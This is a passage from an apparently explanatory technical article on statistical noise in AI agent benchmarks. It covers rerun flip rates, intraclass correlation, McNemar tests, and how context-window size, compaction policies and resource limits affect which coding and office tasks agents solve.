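On the 45 hardest tasks, replacing the model flipped a median of 26%. Replacing the prompt, tools and context management together flipped no more tasks than rerunning the same software. A 13% flip rate on such tasks in a budget sweep would therefore not be unusual.

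Equal flip rates could still hide a real advantage if each harness reliably won its own set of tasks. Liu and Han checked this with two Qwen models. In 12 cases, a pair of harnesses had different results on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in five of these cases, and the winner changed in the other seven. These results show no sign of a reliable advantage, though 12 cases are too few to rule out a modest one.

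A single run would have been misleading in one comparison, which tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a significant difference (p = 0.024 after correction for multiple comparisons). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

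The level of noise also depends on the model. Of 135 task-by-task comparisons between three identical runs of Claude Opus 5 on the hard tasks, only six (4.4%) were flips. When Liu and Han removed the agent's command line, four of the 135 comparisons with those runs were flips, fewer than between the identical runs. They also ran the agent twice without its file-editing tools, which gave 16 flips in one run and seven in the other.

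Two of the limits in this study resemble a context budget. One is the context window, which stops mini-SWE-agent when its history no longer fits, because it doesn't compact. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, this happened on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. The other harnesses, which do compact, solved only three of those 11, so most of the overflows happened on tasks that the model was failing anyway. In a second run, seven of the 11 overflowed again, so whether a task reaches the limit can vary between runs.

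OpenCode's cap on the length of a single response seems to have mattered more. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The cap ended 34 of its attempts, and 33 of those failed. Liu and Han then picked 41 tasks that had failed with a cut-off response or an untouched repository, and reran them. The agent passed 58.5% of the time with nothing changed and 63.4% of the time with an added prompt to continue after a cut-off, a difference well within chance. A developer who had tested only the modified version would have seen the pass rate on these tasks rise from 0% to 63% and credited the new prompt.

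Some tasks fail through bad luck rather than difficulty, so a set of tasks chosen because they failed will include some that succeed on a rerun, whatever the developer changes. Rerunning only the tasks that failed at a small context budget with a larger one will therefore show some recoveries even if the budget has no effect. In a fairer test, Liu and Han ran 73 affected tasks twice under each cap. Raising the cap from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). The lower cap probably does cause some tasks to fail, but far fewer than the original failures suggest.

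### A memory system with a lead smaller than its rerun noise

Rerun noise is just as large in a study of context budgets. In *FlexA-Mem*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system of the same name that stores an agent's full history and builds each prompt from short records of past steps plus details recovered from that history. One of their benchmarks was AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for everyday jobs such as sending money. On its 168 standard tasks, with prompts limited to 4,000 tokens, FlexA-Mem completed 64.3% and the next-best method completed 61.9%.

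Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this 2.4-point lead is not significant, since two runs of the same method at the same budget differed by up to 4.8 points. In their appendix, two runs at 6,000 tokens differed by 7.1 points for a version of the system that shows only the short records, without recovering any detail.

They also ran the full system a second time. Converted from percentages to tasks, the results were:

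| | 4,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | Net gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 108 of 168 | 131 of 168 | 23 |
| Second run | 110 of 168 | 125 of 168 | 15 |

The rerun changed one total by only two tasks and the other by six, but it flipped the results of 15% to 17% of tasks, or about 25 to 29. By the square-root rule, that many flips typically change a total by about five tasks, or 3 points. A lead of 2.4 points, or four tasks, is smaller than that typical change.

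The larger budget helped in both runs, so the average effect looks real, but the individual flips are much harder to interpret. At least 23 tasks must have flipped between the two budgets in the first run, and repeating the run at either budget flips about as many. A list of the tasks gained at 6,000 tokens would therefore include both tasks that needed the larger budget and tasks that succeeded by chance, and one run per budget isn't enough to separate them.

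Some of the study's other results are much larger than the noise. On 417 harder AppWorld tasks, FlexA-Mem led by 11.5 points at 4,000 tokens (p < 0.001). The noise was also much smaller when the model only had to answer a question about a past conversation in one response. Repeating that test at the same budget changed 19 of 440 answers, about 4%. An agent's run has many more points at which a small difference can change what the agent does next.

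### Splitting the variance between tasks and runs

Several studies measure rerun noise by splitting the variation in results into two parts. Results vary between tasks because some are harder than others, and within a task because the agent is inconsistent. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-task share of the total variation. An ICC of 1 means every rerun of a task gives the same result, and an ICC of 0 means all tasks are equally hard and every difference is noise.

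For pass/fail results, the ICC follows from the flip rate. The variance within a task is *p*(1 − *p*), half its chance of flipping. The total variance is *μ*(1 − *μ*), where *μ* is the agent's average success rate. So

ICC = 1 − flip rate / (2*μ*(1 − *μ*)).

An agent that solves half its tasks and flips 13% of all tasks on a rerun has an ICC of 0.74. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task, a rerun would flip half the tasks and the ICC would be zero. A 13% flip rate therefore means the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails most of the tasks.

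Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times per question. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval across documents. They illustrate the measure with two evaluations, both with 73% accuracy, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. By the formula, a rerun would flip about 13% of the results in the first and 28% in the second.

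A higher ICC doesn't always mean fewer flips. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with search had 6.6% accuracy and an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 with search had 44.2% and 0.629. The formula gives a flip rate of about 9% for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5, although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent. GPT-4o fails nearly every task, so its results can rarely flip, and GPT-5's higher ICC reflects larger differences between tasks. For a budget sweep, the flip rate is more useful than the ICC.

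In some benchmarks, noise accounts for most of the variation. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, found an ICC of only 27% to 31% for task completion, and on all nine of its metrics, scores varied more between repeated trials of the same scenario than between scenarios. Average scores can still be steady. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of 26 physics engineering tasks, ran one agent three times and reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for its overall score on that fixed set of tasks.

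None of these figures shows how much of the variation comes from the agent's settings. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) addresses that by calculating an ICC between configurations within a single task. Here a high value means that the configuration matters more than chance does. The paper warns against pooling raw scores from several tasks, because differences in difficulty would then pass for differences between configurations. It also gives the reliability of an average over *n* runs:

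reliability = *n* × ICC / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC).

If the context budget accounted for 20% of the variance in a task's results, a single run at each budget would have a reliability of 0.2. Reaching 0.8 would take 16 runs per budget.

### Why greedy decoding does not remove the noise

A language model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw. Greedy decoding, or setting the temperature to zero, makes it take the most probable token every time, but in practice reruns still differ. Liu and Han cite a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), who ran unchanged setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Scores for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

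Part of the reason is that the model's servers process many requests together, and the load can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In an agent, one changed token can lead to a different command, whose output then changes the prompt at every later step.

The rest of the system also adds randomness. Mustahsan and colleagues list slow or unstable services, rate limits, retries, timeouts and inconsistent scoring as sources. They counted any answer that took over 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure. In the drug-discovery agent, the candidate-molecule generator samples at random regardless of what the language model does.

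Researchers also often cannot control decoding. The three harnesses in Liu and Han's study send no sampling settings, so the model's provider chooses them. *Harness or Model?* (2026), another comparison of coding harnesses, notes that none of the harnesses it tested lets the user fix the random seed, so each repeated run samples anew.

Even if an agent were perfectly repeatable, its rerun flip rate of zero would understate the noise in a comparison between context budgets. Changing the budget can change the prompt, and on a borderline task any small change to the prompt might tip the result. A flip could therefore reflect the loss of something important or merely the altered wording. Repeatability would still help, because the two runs would be identical whenever the budget cut nothing and the model had no other sign of it. Every flip would then come from a task where the budget changed the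 prompt.

### A sweep of computing resources

A sweep can find an effect that exceeds the noise. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described a sweep that did so for a different kind of budget, the memory and processing power available to the agent's programs. The benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic had been enforcing these amounts as hard limits, so a brief spike in memory use could kill a run that was going well.

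The company tested six settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks:

| Change in limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | 5.8% to 2.1% (p < 0.001) | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
| 3x to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| 1x to no limit | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3x, the extra room prevented crashes but turned few failures into successes. Anthropic found that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, much like the overflowing runs of mini-SWE-agent. Beyond 3x, the success rate rose by more than twice as much as the error rate fell. Fewer crashes can't account for all of that gain, so the agent must also have solved tasks it had previously failed without crashing. Anthropic attributes this to approaches that need generous limits, such as installing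 large software packages or running tests that use a lot of memory.

Anthropic names two tasks on which results improved markedly with more memory, rstan-to-pystan and compile-compcert. It also describes bn-fit-modify, on which some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit, so whether the limit matters depends on the model as well as the task. Anthropic didn't publish results for every task, so the 6 points could come from a handful of sensitive tasks or from small gains on many.

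In a smaller experiment on SWE-bench, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times at each memory setting, and the success rate was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic reports no significance test, but the flip rates above allow a rough one. If a rerun flips 7% to 13% of these problems, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 to 2.4 points, enough to hide the gain. Averaging ten runs at each setting reduces the standard deviation to about 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the gain is two to three times as large.

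Anthropic recommends setting a limit loose enough to prevent accidental crashes, but tight enough that scores stay within noise of those under strict enforcement. Terminal-Bench followed this method for version 4.0, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the final scores. The same procedure would work for context budgets. But "within noise" is a weak standard if the noise is large. The score at 3x was nearly 2 points higher than at 1x, and a p-value of 0.40 means only that the experiment couldn't distinguish such a gain from chance.

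Anthropic also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though it did not measure this. The probable cause is that the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. A researcher who runs one context budget in the morning and another in the evening could mistake a time-of-day difference for an effect of the budget.

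## A coding agent at three context window sizes

The drug-discovery sweep produced only two flips, which chance could explain. The effect was much larger in a sweep of a coding agent. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran one model on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with context windows of 20,480, 43,008 and 262,144 tokens. When the harness stopped each run once the window was full, the agent solved 43 tasks at the smallest window and 102 at the largest. When the harness instead shortened old tool results to make room, the agent solved 72 tasks at the smallest window and 101 at the largest.

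### Stopping a run or shortening its history

The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, run with weights compressed to four bits and greedy decoding. Lewis built the harness, Yuj, and tested two configurations of it. Each attempt had a 480-second limit and no network access.

The stopping configuration sends the model the whole conversation at every step. When the conversation no longer fits, the run ends, even if the agent hasn't finished its patch.

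The shortening configuration keeps the complete record but shows the model a reduced version of it. Once the estimated prompt reaches half the window, the harness cuts the middle out of older tool results, without using a model to summarize them. The four newest results stay whole. For the rest, the number of characters kept halves each time a result's age doubles, where age is the number of newer results. In one run on a Django task, shortening began at turn 60 and reduced a tool result from 26,684 characters to 512.

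This configuration also has two features that don't depend on the size of the window. A detector looks for repeated failures, or repeated reading without an edit, and tells the model to change its approach. A set of safeguards rewrites or blocks commands likely to cause trouble. At the smallest window, the detector intervened in 31 runs, the safeguards rewrote commands in 117, and the configuration shortened text in 140. Lewis tested all three together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

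The paper gives the number of tasks each configuration solved and the number that only one of them solved. The other columns follow by subtraction.

| Window (tokens) | Solved when stopping | Solved when shortening | Both | Only stopping | Only shortening | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 38 | 5 | 34 | 92 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 67 | 9 | 20 | 73 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 92 | 10 | 9 | 58 |

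### The exact McNemar test

Lewis compared the configurations at each window using the exact McNemar test. It ignores tasks that both configurations solve or both fail, because they favor neither side. If the configurations were equally good, each remaining task would be equally likely to be solved by either one. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

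Let *n* be the number of tasks on which the two disagree and *c* the smaller of the two counts. Then

*p* = 2 × (number of ways to choose *c* or fewer of the *n* tasks) / 2^*n*,

with a maximum of 1. The factor of 2 is there because the split could have gone either way.

At 43,008 tokens, the configurations disagree on 29 tasks, nine of which only the stopping configuration solved. Of the 2^29 (536,870,912) ways those disagreements could fall, 16,489,546 give the stopping configuration nine or fewer tasks. That is 3.07%, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives *p* = 0.061. At 20,480 tokens, the split is 34 to 5, and *p* is about two in a million. At the largest window, the split is 10 to 9, as even as 19 tasks allow, and *p* is 1.

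With only two settings, Cochran's Q from the drug-discovery example reduces to the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum. For 20 and 9, that is 121 / 29 = 4.17, and the chi-square approximation gives *p* = 0.04. The approximation and the exact test fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. Lewis's 95% interval for the same comparison, from resampling tasks, also just excludes zero (0.6 to 13.0 percentage points). The evidence for a difference at this window is moderate, and our conclusion shouldn't depend on which test we use.

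Liu and Han point out that the exact test can never give a significant result with fewer than six disagreements, even if all favor the same side, because five out of five gives *p* = 2/32 = 0.0625. The test therefore can't show a significant difference for an agent whose results change on only a handful of tasks.

The test also treats tasks as independent, although the 169 tasks come from 11 code repositories and tasks from the same repository have much in common. When Lewis compared whole repositories at the smallest window, shortening did better than stopping in six and tied with it in the other five (*p* = 0.0625 after correction for multiple tests). The direction is consistent, but the task-level *p*-value of two in a million overstates the certainty.

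### Following each configuration across the windows

The McNemar results compare two configurations at the same window. To measure sensitivity to the budget, we have to follow one configuration from window to window. The paper doesn't report those flips, but the bounds from the first section narrow them down:

| Smallest to largest window | Net gain | Fewest possible flips | Most possible flips |
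|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 59 | 59 (35% of tasks) | 145 |
| Shortening | 29 | 29 (17% of tasks) | 165 |

The true numbers are probably above the minimum, since rerun noise adds flips in both directions.

Both gains are statistically significant at the 5% level, whatever the exact flips were. For a fixed net gain, the McNemar p-value is highest when the number of flips is highest. With the most flips possible, the stopping configuration would have gained 102 tasks and lost 43, for a p-value far below 0.0001. The shortening configuration would have gained 97 and lost 68, for a p-value of about 0.03.

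An exact count should be possible because Lewis published task_outcomes.tsv, which lists, for each task and configuration, how many of the required tests the patch fixed. The 169 task IDs are the same at every window size, so anyone can match the results task by task. The count would also need the evaluator's final verdict, because a patch can fix every required test and still break something else.

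The same cut in the window caused a net loss of about twice as many tasks in the stopping configuration as in the shortening one. A task's sensitivity to the budget therefore depends on the harness as well as the task. At 20,480 tokens, 34 tasks failed under one configuration and succeeded under the other, with the same model. A list of "tasks that need a large window" based on the stopping runs would include many that need only a different harness.

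Exceeding the context budget also doesn't necessarily make a run fail. At the smallest window, the shortening configuration removed text in 140 of its 169 runs, yet it solved only 29 fewer tasks than at the largest window. At 43,008 tokens, it removed text in 107 runs and solved 14 fewer.

Much of the stopping configuration's loss probably comes from unfinished work. At the smallest window, it averaged 19 model calls per task, while the shortening configuration averaged 39 and used about twice as many prompt tokens in total. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested five ways of managing context at four window sizes with four models, and found that managing context helps more as the window shrinks, mostly because it prevents runs from overflowing. Context management made the runs longer but didn't change the agent's behavior much.

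The gain from shortening also varied by model. Lewis repeated the test at 20,480 tokens with three other models, on the same tasks and without retuning the shortening rules. Shortening raised the number of tasks solved from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 for Nemotron, though the gain for Nemotron isn't significant on its own (*p* = 0.06). Lewis didn't run the three models at the larger windows, so we don't know how many tasks each would have lost as the window shrank.

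Lewis ran the three windows in successive campaigns, so other changes between campaigns could have contributed to the gains in every comparison across windows. Those changes are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The two configurations ran in the same campaign at each window, so a change that helped both equally would not have affected shortening's lead, which shrank from 29 tasks to 11 and then to −1.

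### Nineteen differences when the window never fills

On the Verified tasks, no run in either configuration ended at the limit of the 262,144-token window. The totals differ by one task, so from the averages we would conclude that the choice of configuration no longer matters. But the lists of solved tasks still differ on 19 tasks, or 11%, and we might conclude that these depend on the configuration.

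Rerun noise is enough to account for them. Liu and Han reran the same model, with nothing changed, on about 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 13% of the results flipped. At that rate, a rerun of Lewis's 169 tasks would flip about 22. The setups differ, since Liu and Han used uncompressed weights and didn't use greedy decoding, so Lewis's agent may be less noisy. But when Lewis reran the shortening configuration on 15 tasks in a side experiment, the number solved went from six to seven, so at least one result changed. The main experiment ran each task only once per configuration and window, so it can't measure this variation.

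Some of the 19 may still be real effects of the configuration. At this window, shortening doesn't start until the prompt reaches about 131,000 tokens, but the detector and the command safeguards can activate at any point.

Swapping whole harnesses can also produce nearly equal totals with different solved tasks. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), a Qwen model solved almost the same number of 413 software issues in two harnesses, but in each it solved dozens that it missed in the other. At a flip rate of 13%, rerunning the same setup would change about 54 results, roughly half of them in each direction, so dozens of differences on each side aren't by themselves evidence that the harnesses have different strengths.

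By the same standard, the five tasks that only the stopping configuration solved at the smallest window are few enough to be noise, so there is little sign that shortening caused failures. The 34 tasks that only the shortening configuration solved are far too many to be chance.

### Predicting which tasks a window will break

The drug-discovery study defined "harder targets" only by the flips themselves. Lewis offers a measure that doesn't depend on them. A task's reading demand is the number of prompt tokens the agent used before its first change to the source code in an earlier run with a large window. Dividing this number by the size of the smaller window gives a form of context pressure. A ratio of 0.5 means reading alone would fill half the window.

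Lewis then looked at which runs filled the window before making any change to the source code, and fitted a logistic curve to them:

chance of stopping while reading = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × log₂(demand / window))).

The constants *a* and *b* come from the data. The reading boundary is the ratio at which the chance is 50%, which is 2^(−*a*/*b*). For each benchmark, Lewis fitted one curve to the stopping configuration and another to the shortening one:

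| Benchmark | Window | Boundary when stopping (95% interval) | Multiplied by shortening (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 0.71 (0.59–0.84) | 2.53 (1.81–3.59) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 | 0.97 (0.90–1.04) | 2.21 (1.80–3.25) |
| FeatureBench | 47,104 | 0.93 (0.82–1.01) | 2.26 (1.86–2.56) |

SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of repository tasks, and FeatureBench asks agents to build new features.

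On the Verified tasks, a boundary of 0.71 corresponds to about 14,500 tokens of reading. If a task needs that much, the stopping configuration has a 50% chance of running out of context before it edits anything. With shortening, that chance reaches 50% at about 36,800 tokens, well beyond the window size.

If the same ratio held at 43,008 tokens, the boundary for stopping would move to about 30,500 tokens. Tasks with a reading demand between 14,500 and 30,500 tokens would be the most likely to gain from the larger window. This is an extrapolation, because Lewis fitted the Verified curve only at the smallest window.

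For the stopping configuration, demand is almost bound to be linked to early stops, because a run that needs more text before its first edit than the window holds can't reach that edit. How far shortening moves the boundary is more informative. Demand is also an imperfect forecast, because the agent may read more or less on the next attempt.

Stopping early doesn't always make the agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved, either. Both configurations failed 58 of the 169 tasks even at the largest window, so a smaller window could do little to worsen the results on those tasks. The tasks most likely to be budget-sensitive are those above the boundary that the agent solves when it has plenty of room. The paper doesn't report how well that rule identifies the tasks whose outcomes flipped.

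An agent that runs out of room before its first edit should fail nearly every time, as task E did in the invented example of concentrated sensitivity. But in this sweep, a large number of tasks are affected. The sweep may therefore combine the two patterns of sensitivity, with the budget affecting much of the benchmark and mostly causing outright failures. Repeated runs at the smallest window would test this.

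### How the choice of tasks affects apparent breadth

For SWE-bench Pro, Lewis kept only the 316 tasks whose reading demand crossed a threshold in an earlier run. A small window is more likely to make the agent fail these tasks than others, so the share of tasks that flip should be higher here than on the full benchmark.

The final set of 169 Verified tasks comes from what Lewis calls the "original pressure pool" of 187, out of 500 in the full benchmark. If none of the other 331 tasks flipped, the stopping configuration's minimum of 59 flips would fall from 35% of the final set to 12% of the full benchmark. The shortening configuration's share would fall from 17% to 6%. Some of the excluded tasks would surely flip too, if only through noise, so these figures show how much selection could matter and are not estimates for the full benchmark.

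The time limit may have had the opposite effect. Lewis dropped 18 tasks from the pool because they didn't produce complete results for both configurations within 480 seconds. Slow runs tend to build up long histories, so the dropped tasks may have been especially sensitive to window size.

FeatureBench provides a check because Lewis used all 183 tasks that would run, regardless of how much reading they required. The number of tasks solved is too small to help here. The stopping configuration solved two tasks at 47,104 tokens and five at 262,144, so at most seven could have changed between solved and unsolved.

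Partial credit, which Lewis measured as the share of a task's required tests that the patch fixed, is more informative. Its average over the benchmark rose with the larger window, from 10.5% to 23.9% for the stopping configuration and from 19.6% to 30.7% for the shortening one. The window therefore seems to matter on unscreened tasks as well, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the runs at the two windows used different versions of the harness.

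### Growing the task's context instead of shrinking the window

Context pressure also rises if the window stays the same and the task requires reading more text. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) applies this principle to 15 office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from a course website and an email inbox. The instructions stay fixed while a generator adds courses, emails, products or database records. The researchers measure the size of each task as the total number of tokens in the tool outputs that an agent would need to read.

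They tested seven lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random versions of every task at each length. That makes 75 runs per model and length. Converted from percentages to runs, two of the models, both from late 2025, had these numbers of successes out of 75:

| Length (thousands of tokens) | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Medium | 54 | 53 | 45 | 39 | 33 | 29 | 16 |
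| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 59 | 60 | 46 | 34 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

The paper reports only averages, but the declines are large enough to show that both models did worse on more than half of the 15 tasks. DeepSeek had 54 fewer successes at the longest length than at the shortest. Each task has five runs per length and can lose at most five successes, so at least 11 tasks did worse. GPT-5.2 lost 38 successes, so at least eight tasks did worse. The averages don't show which tasks these were, or whether they became impossible or just less reliable.

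DeepSeek's context window held only 130,000 tokens, and the harness dropped the oldest text beyond that, so the limit may explain part of its decline. GPT-5.2's window held 400,000 tokens, and its runs at the longest setting averaged about 158,000, so running out of context can't have been its main problem.

GPT-5.2 often retrieved too little of the available data. At the longest setting, its tool outputs averaged about 125,000 tokens, roughly half of what the environment contained. Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to find slow-selling products in an online shop. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found none that qualified and submitted an empty list. A larger window would not have fixed that mistake. GPT-5.2 did better on average when it could write code that called the tools and returned only the processed result. Its success rate at 128,000 tokens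 rose from 38.7% to 49.3%, and its runs became shorter.

A longer environment also gives the agent more work, because more courses mean more exams to find, and one missing or wrong entry fails the whole task. The decline in LOCA-bench therefore mixes the effects of more context and more work. Shrinking the window, as Lewis did, leaves the amount of work unchanged.

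## Compaction settings that keep the average but change the tasks solved

Lewis's stopping configuration ended a run once the window was full. Deployed harnesses usually compact the history before that point, so their developers must decide when to compact and what to remove. Satish and colleagues varied those decisions in nearly 35,000 agent runs. They ran each task three times at each setting and, unlike most researchers, published how many tasks each setting gained and lost.

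### Three choices in a compaction policy

The study breaks a compaction policy into three choices:

- How to shorten the history. A policy can truncate it, clear old tool results or summarize. A summary can be free-form or follow fixed headings, and a partial summary leaves the most recent messages intact. Some policies combine methods, for example by clearing tool results and then summarizing what remains.
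- When to compact. Most policies act when the history exceeds a threshold in tokens. Others clear an old tool result at every step, even if the history is still short.
- How much to remove. A depth of 0.5 cuts the history to half its length. For methods with adjustable depth, the study also tested 0.3 and 0.7.

These choices give 63 policies with a threshold. Two more policies, one that clears at every step without a threshold and one that keeps the full history, bring the total to 65.

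The agent, mini-SWE-agent with compaction added, ran on three small open-weight models: GLM-4.7-Flash, Devstral-Small-2-24B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The tasks were 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 40 command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 1.0. All three models attempted every task with the full history and with 12 compaction policies, at one threshold and a depth of 0.5. Qwen and Devstral also attempted 25 of the SWE-bench tasks and 15 of the Terminal-Bench tasks at the other thresholds and depths.

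### Setting thresholds from observed demand

To choose the thresholds, Satish and colleagues first ran the tasks without compaction and recorded each run's peak context, the largest prompt in any single model call. They then set tight, primary and loose thresholds near the 5th, 15th and 25th percentiles of those peaks:

| Benchmark | Model | Tight | Primary | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
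| SWE-bench Verified | Devstral | 17,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM | 10,000 | 13,000 | 15,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | Qwen | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | Devstral | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM | not tested | 3,000 | not tested |

About 85% of runs have a peak above the 15th percentile, so the primary threshold affects most tasks by design. The exact share may differ because the harness counts tokens slightly differently during a run. Choosing the threshold this way avoids a problem in the drug-discovery sweep, where several budgets cut nothing on most targets. It also makes the models easier to compare, since each threshold affects a similar share of every model's runs.

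However, these results don't measure how often compaction causes failures in ordinary use. Qwen's window held 102,400 tokens, so the primary threshold triggered compaction when the window was about 15% full. The coding agents in the first section don't compact until the window is at least half full, and few Copilot sessions contained any compaction. The Terminal-Bench thresholds are even lower, and that benchmark's long tool outputs quickly refill the context. With truncation, Qwen compacted about nine times per run on Terminal-Bench, compared with fewer than two on SWE-bench.

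### Tasks gained and lost

For the task-level comparison, Satish and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least two of its three runs succeeded. By this rule, Qwen solved 53 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks with its full history. The 12 compaction policies each gained between 2 and 7 of the 47 tasks it had failed, and lost between 6 and 14 of the 53 it had solved. They give the full breakdown for three policies, to which the table adds turnover and an exact McNemar test:

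| Policy | Gained | Lost | Solved | Turnover | Net change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tool results, then summarize | 7 | 8 | 52 | 15 | −1 | 1.00 |
| Partial summary with fixed headings | 7 | 9 | 51 | 16 | −2 | 0.80 |
| Truncate | 3 | 14 | 42 | 17 | −11 | 0.013 |

Clearing and summarizing nearly matches the full history on average, but the two give different results on 15 tasks. Truncation changes the results on about as many tasks, but its net result is far worse. To judge whether a policy is harmful, we therefore need to know how many of those changes are gains and how many are losses. Even for truncation, the evidence from this one test is moderate, because the *p*-value of 0.013 rises to about 0.15 after a standard correction for comparing 12 policies.

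Compaction may make an agent fail a task by causing it to run out of steps or time, as well as by removing information it needs. Clearing a tool result at every step lowered Devstral's success rate on SWE-bench from 55.7% to 38.7%, while the same policy changed the rates for Qwen and GLM by less than two points. Devstral's runs under that policy took about 1.4 times as long and often hit the step limit. GLM often ran out of time when it summarized its whole history. The agents might solve some of these tasks under the same compaction policy if the step or time limit were looser.

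### How much turnover would a rerun produce?

Satish and colleagues compare every policy with the full history, but they don't compare the full history with a second set of three full-history runs. We can estimate the result of that missing comparison, which depends mostly on how many tasks have success rates near 50%.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, provide suitable data, because the agents they reran on SWE-bench Verified never compacted their history. The table shows two of those agents:

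| Agent | Average success | Solved at least once in five runs | Solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

Suppose that the success probabilities of an agent's tasks follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on its mean and its intraclass correlation (ICC). An ICC of about 0.7 closely reproduces both five-run figures for Devstral-2, and DeepSWE-preview's figures suggest 0.55 to 0.65. With the mean set to Qwen's 53%, two majority-of-three verdicts would disagree on average on about 10 of every 100 tasks at an ICC of 0.7, and on 13 to 15 at an ICC of 0.55 to 0.65.

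Other measurements support the low end of that range. Liu and Han measured a 13% flip rate between single runs of a closely related Qwen model, which implies about 9 flips between majority verdicts. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, found a similar single-run flip rate at temperature zero, where 113 of 980 tasks flipped for one model and 104 of 820 for another.

If a rerun of the full history changed the outcome of 9 to 15 tasks, it would gain roughly five to seven and lose about as many. No compaction policy gained more than seven, so there is no sign that compaction helped Qwen solve tasks it would otherwise fail, although it may have done so on a few. Losing six tasks would be unremarkable, but truncation lost 14, about twice as many as a rerun should.

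All 12 policies are also compared against the same three full-history runs. If the agent was lucky on a borderline task in two of those runs, that task will tend to count as a loss for many policies. Seeing the same loss under several policies is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Recovering flips from a confidence interval

In an earlier study, *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of compaction using only averages. They ran SWE-agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in five model configurations. Their masking method is tool-result clearing, applied to outputs more than ten turns old. Their summarizing method condenses 21 turns at a time and keeps the latest ten intact. Both methods cut costs by about half in most configurations, and summarizing didn't consistently solve more tasks than masking.

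Lindenbauer and colleagues don't report gains and losses, but they do give 95% confidence intervals for the difference between each method and the full history on the same tasks. From these we can estimate the number of flips. As with reruns, each task adds one, subtracts one or changes nothing, but the average difference *d* needn't be zero, so the variance per task is the flip rate minus *d*². If the interval extends a distance *h* on either side of *d*, and there are *n* tasks, then

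flip rate ≈ *n* × (*h* / 1.96)² + *d*².

For masking with Qwen3-Coder, the difference was 1.4 points with an interval of −1.6 to 4.4. Putting in *d* = 0.014, *h* = 0.03 and *n* = 500 gives a flip rate of 11.7%, or about 59 tasks. The net change was seven tasks, so masking gained about 33 and lost about 26. The same calculation for every configuration, with flips rounded to the nearest five, gives:

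| Model | Masking: net change | Masking: flips | Summarizing: net change | Summarizing: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −10 | 60 | −5 | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | +8 | 85 | +9 | 85 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | +7 | 60 | +2 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +14 | 85 | +16 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | −20 | 95 | −45 | 105 |

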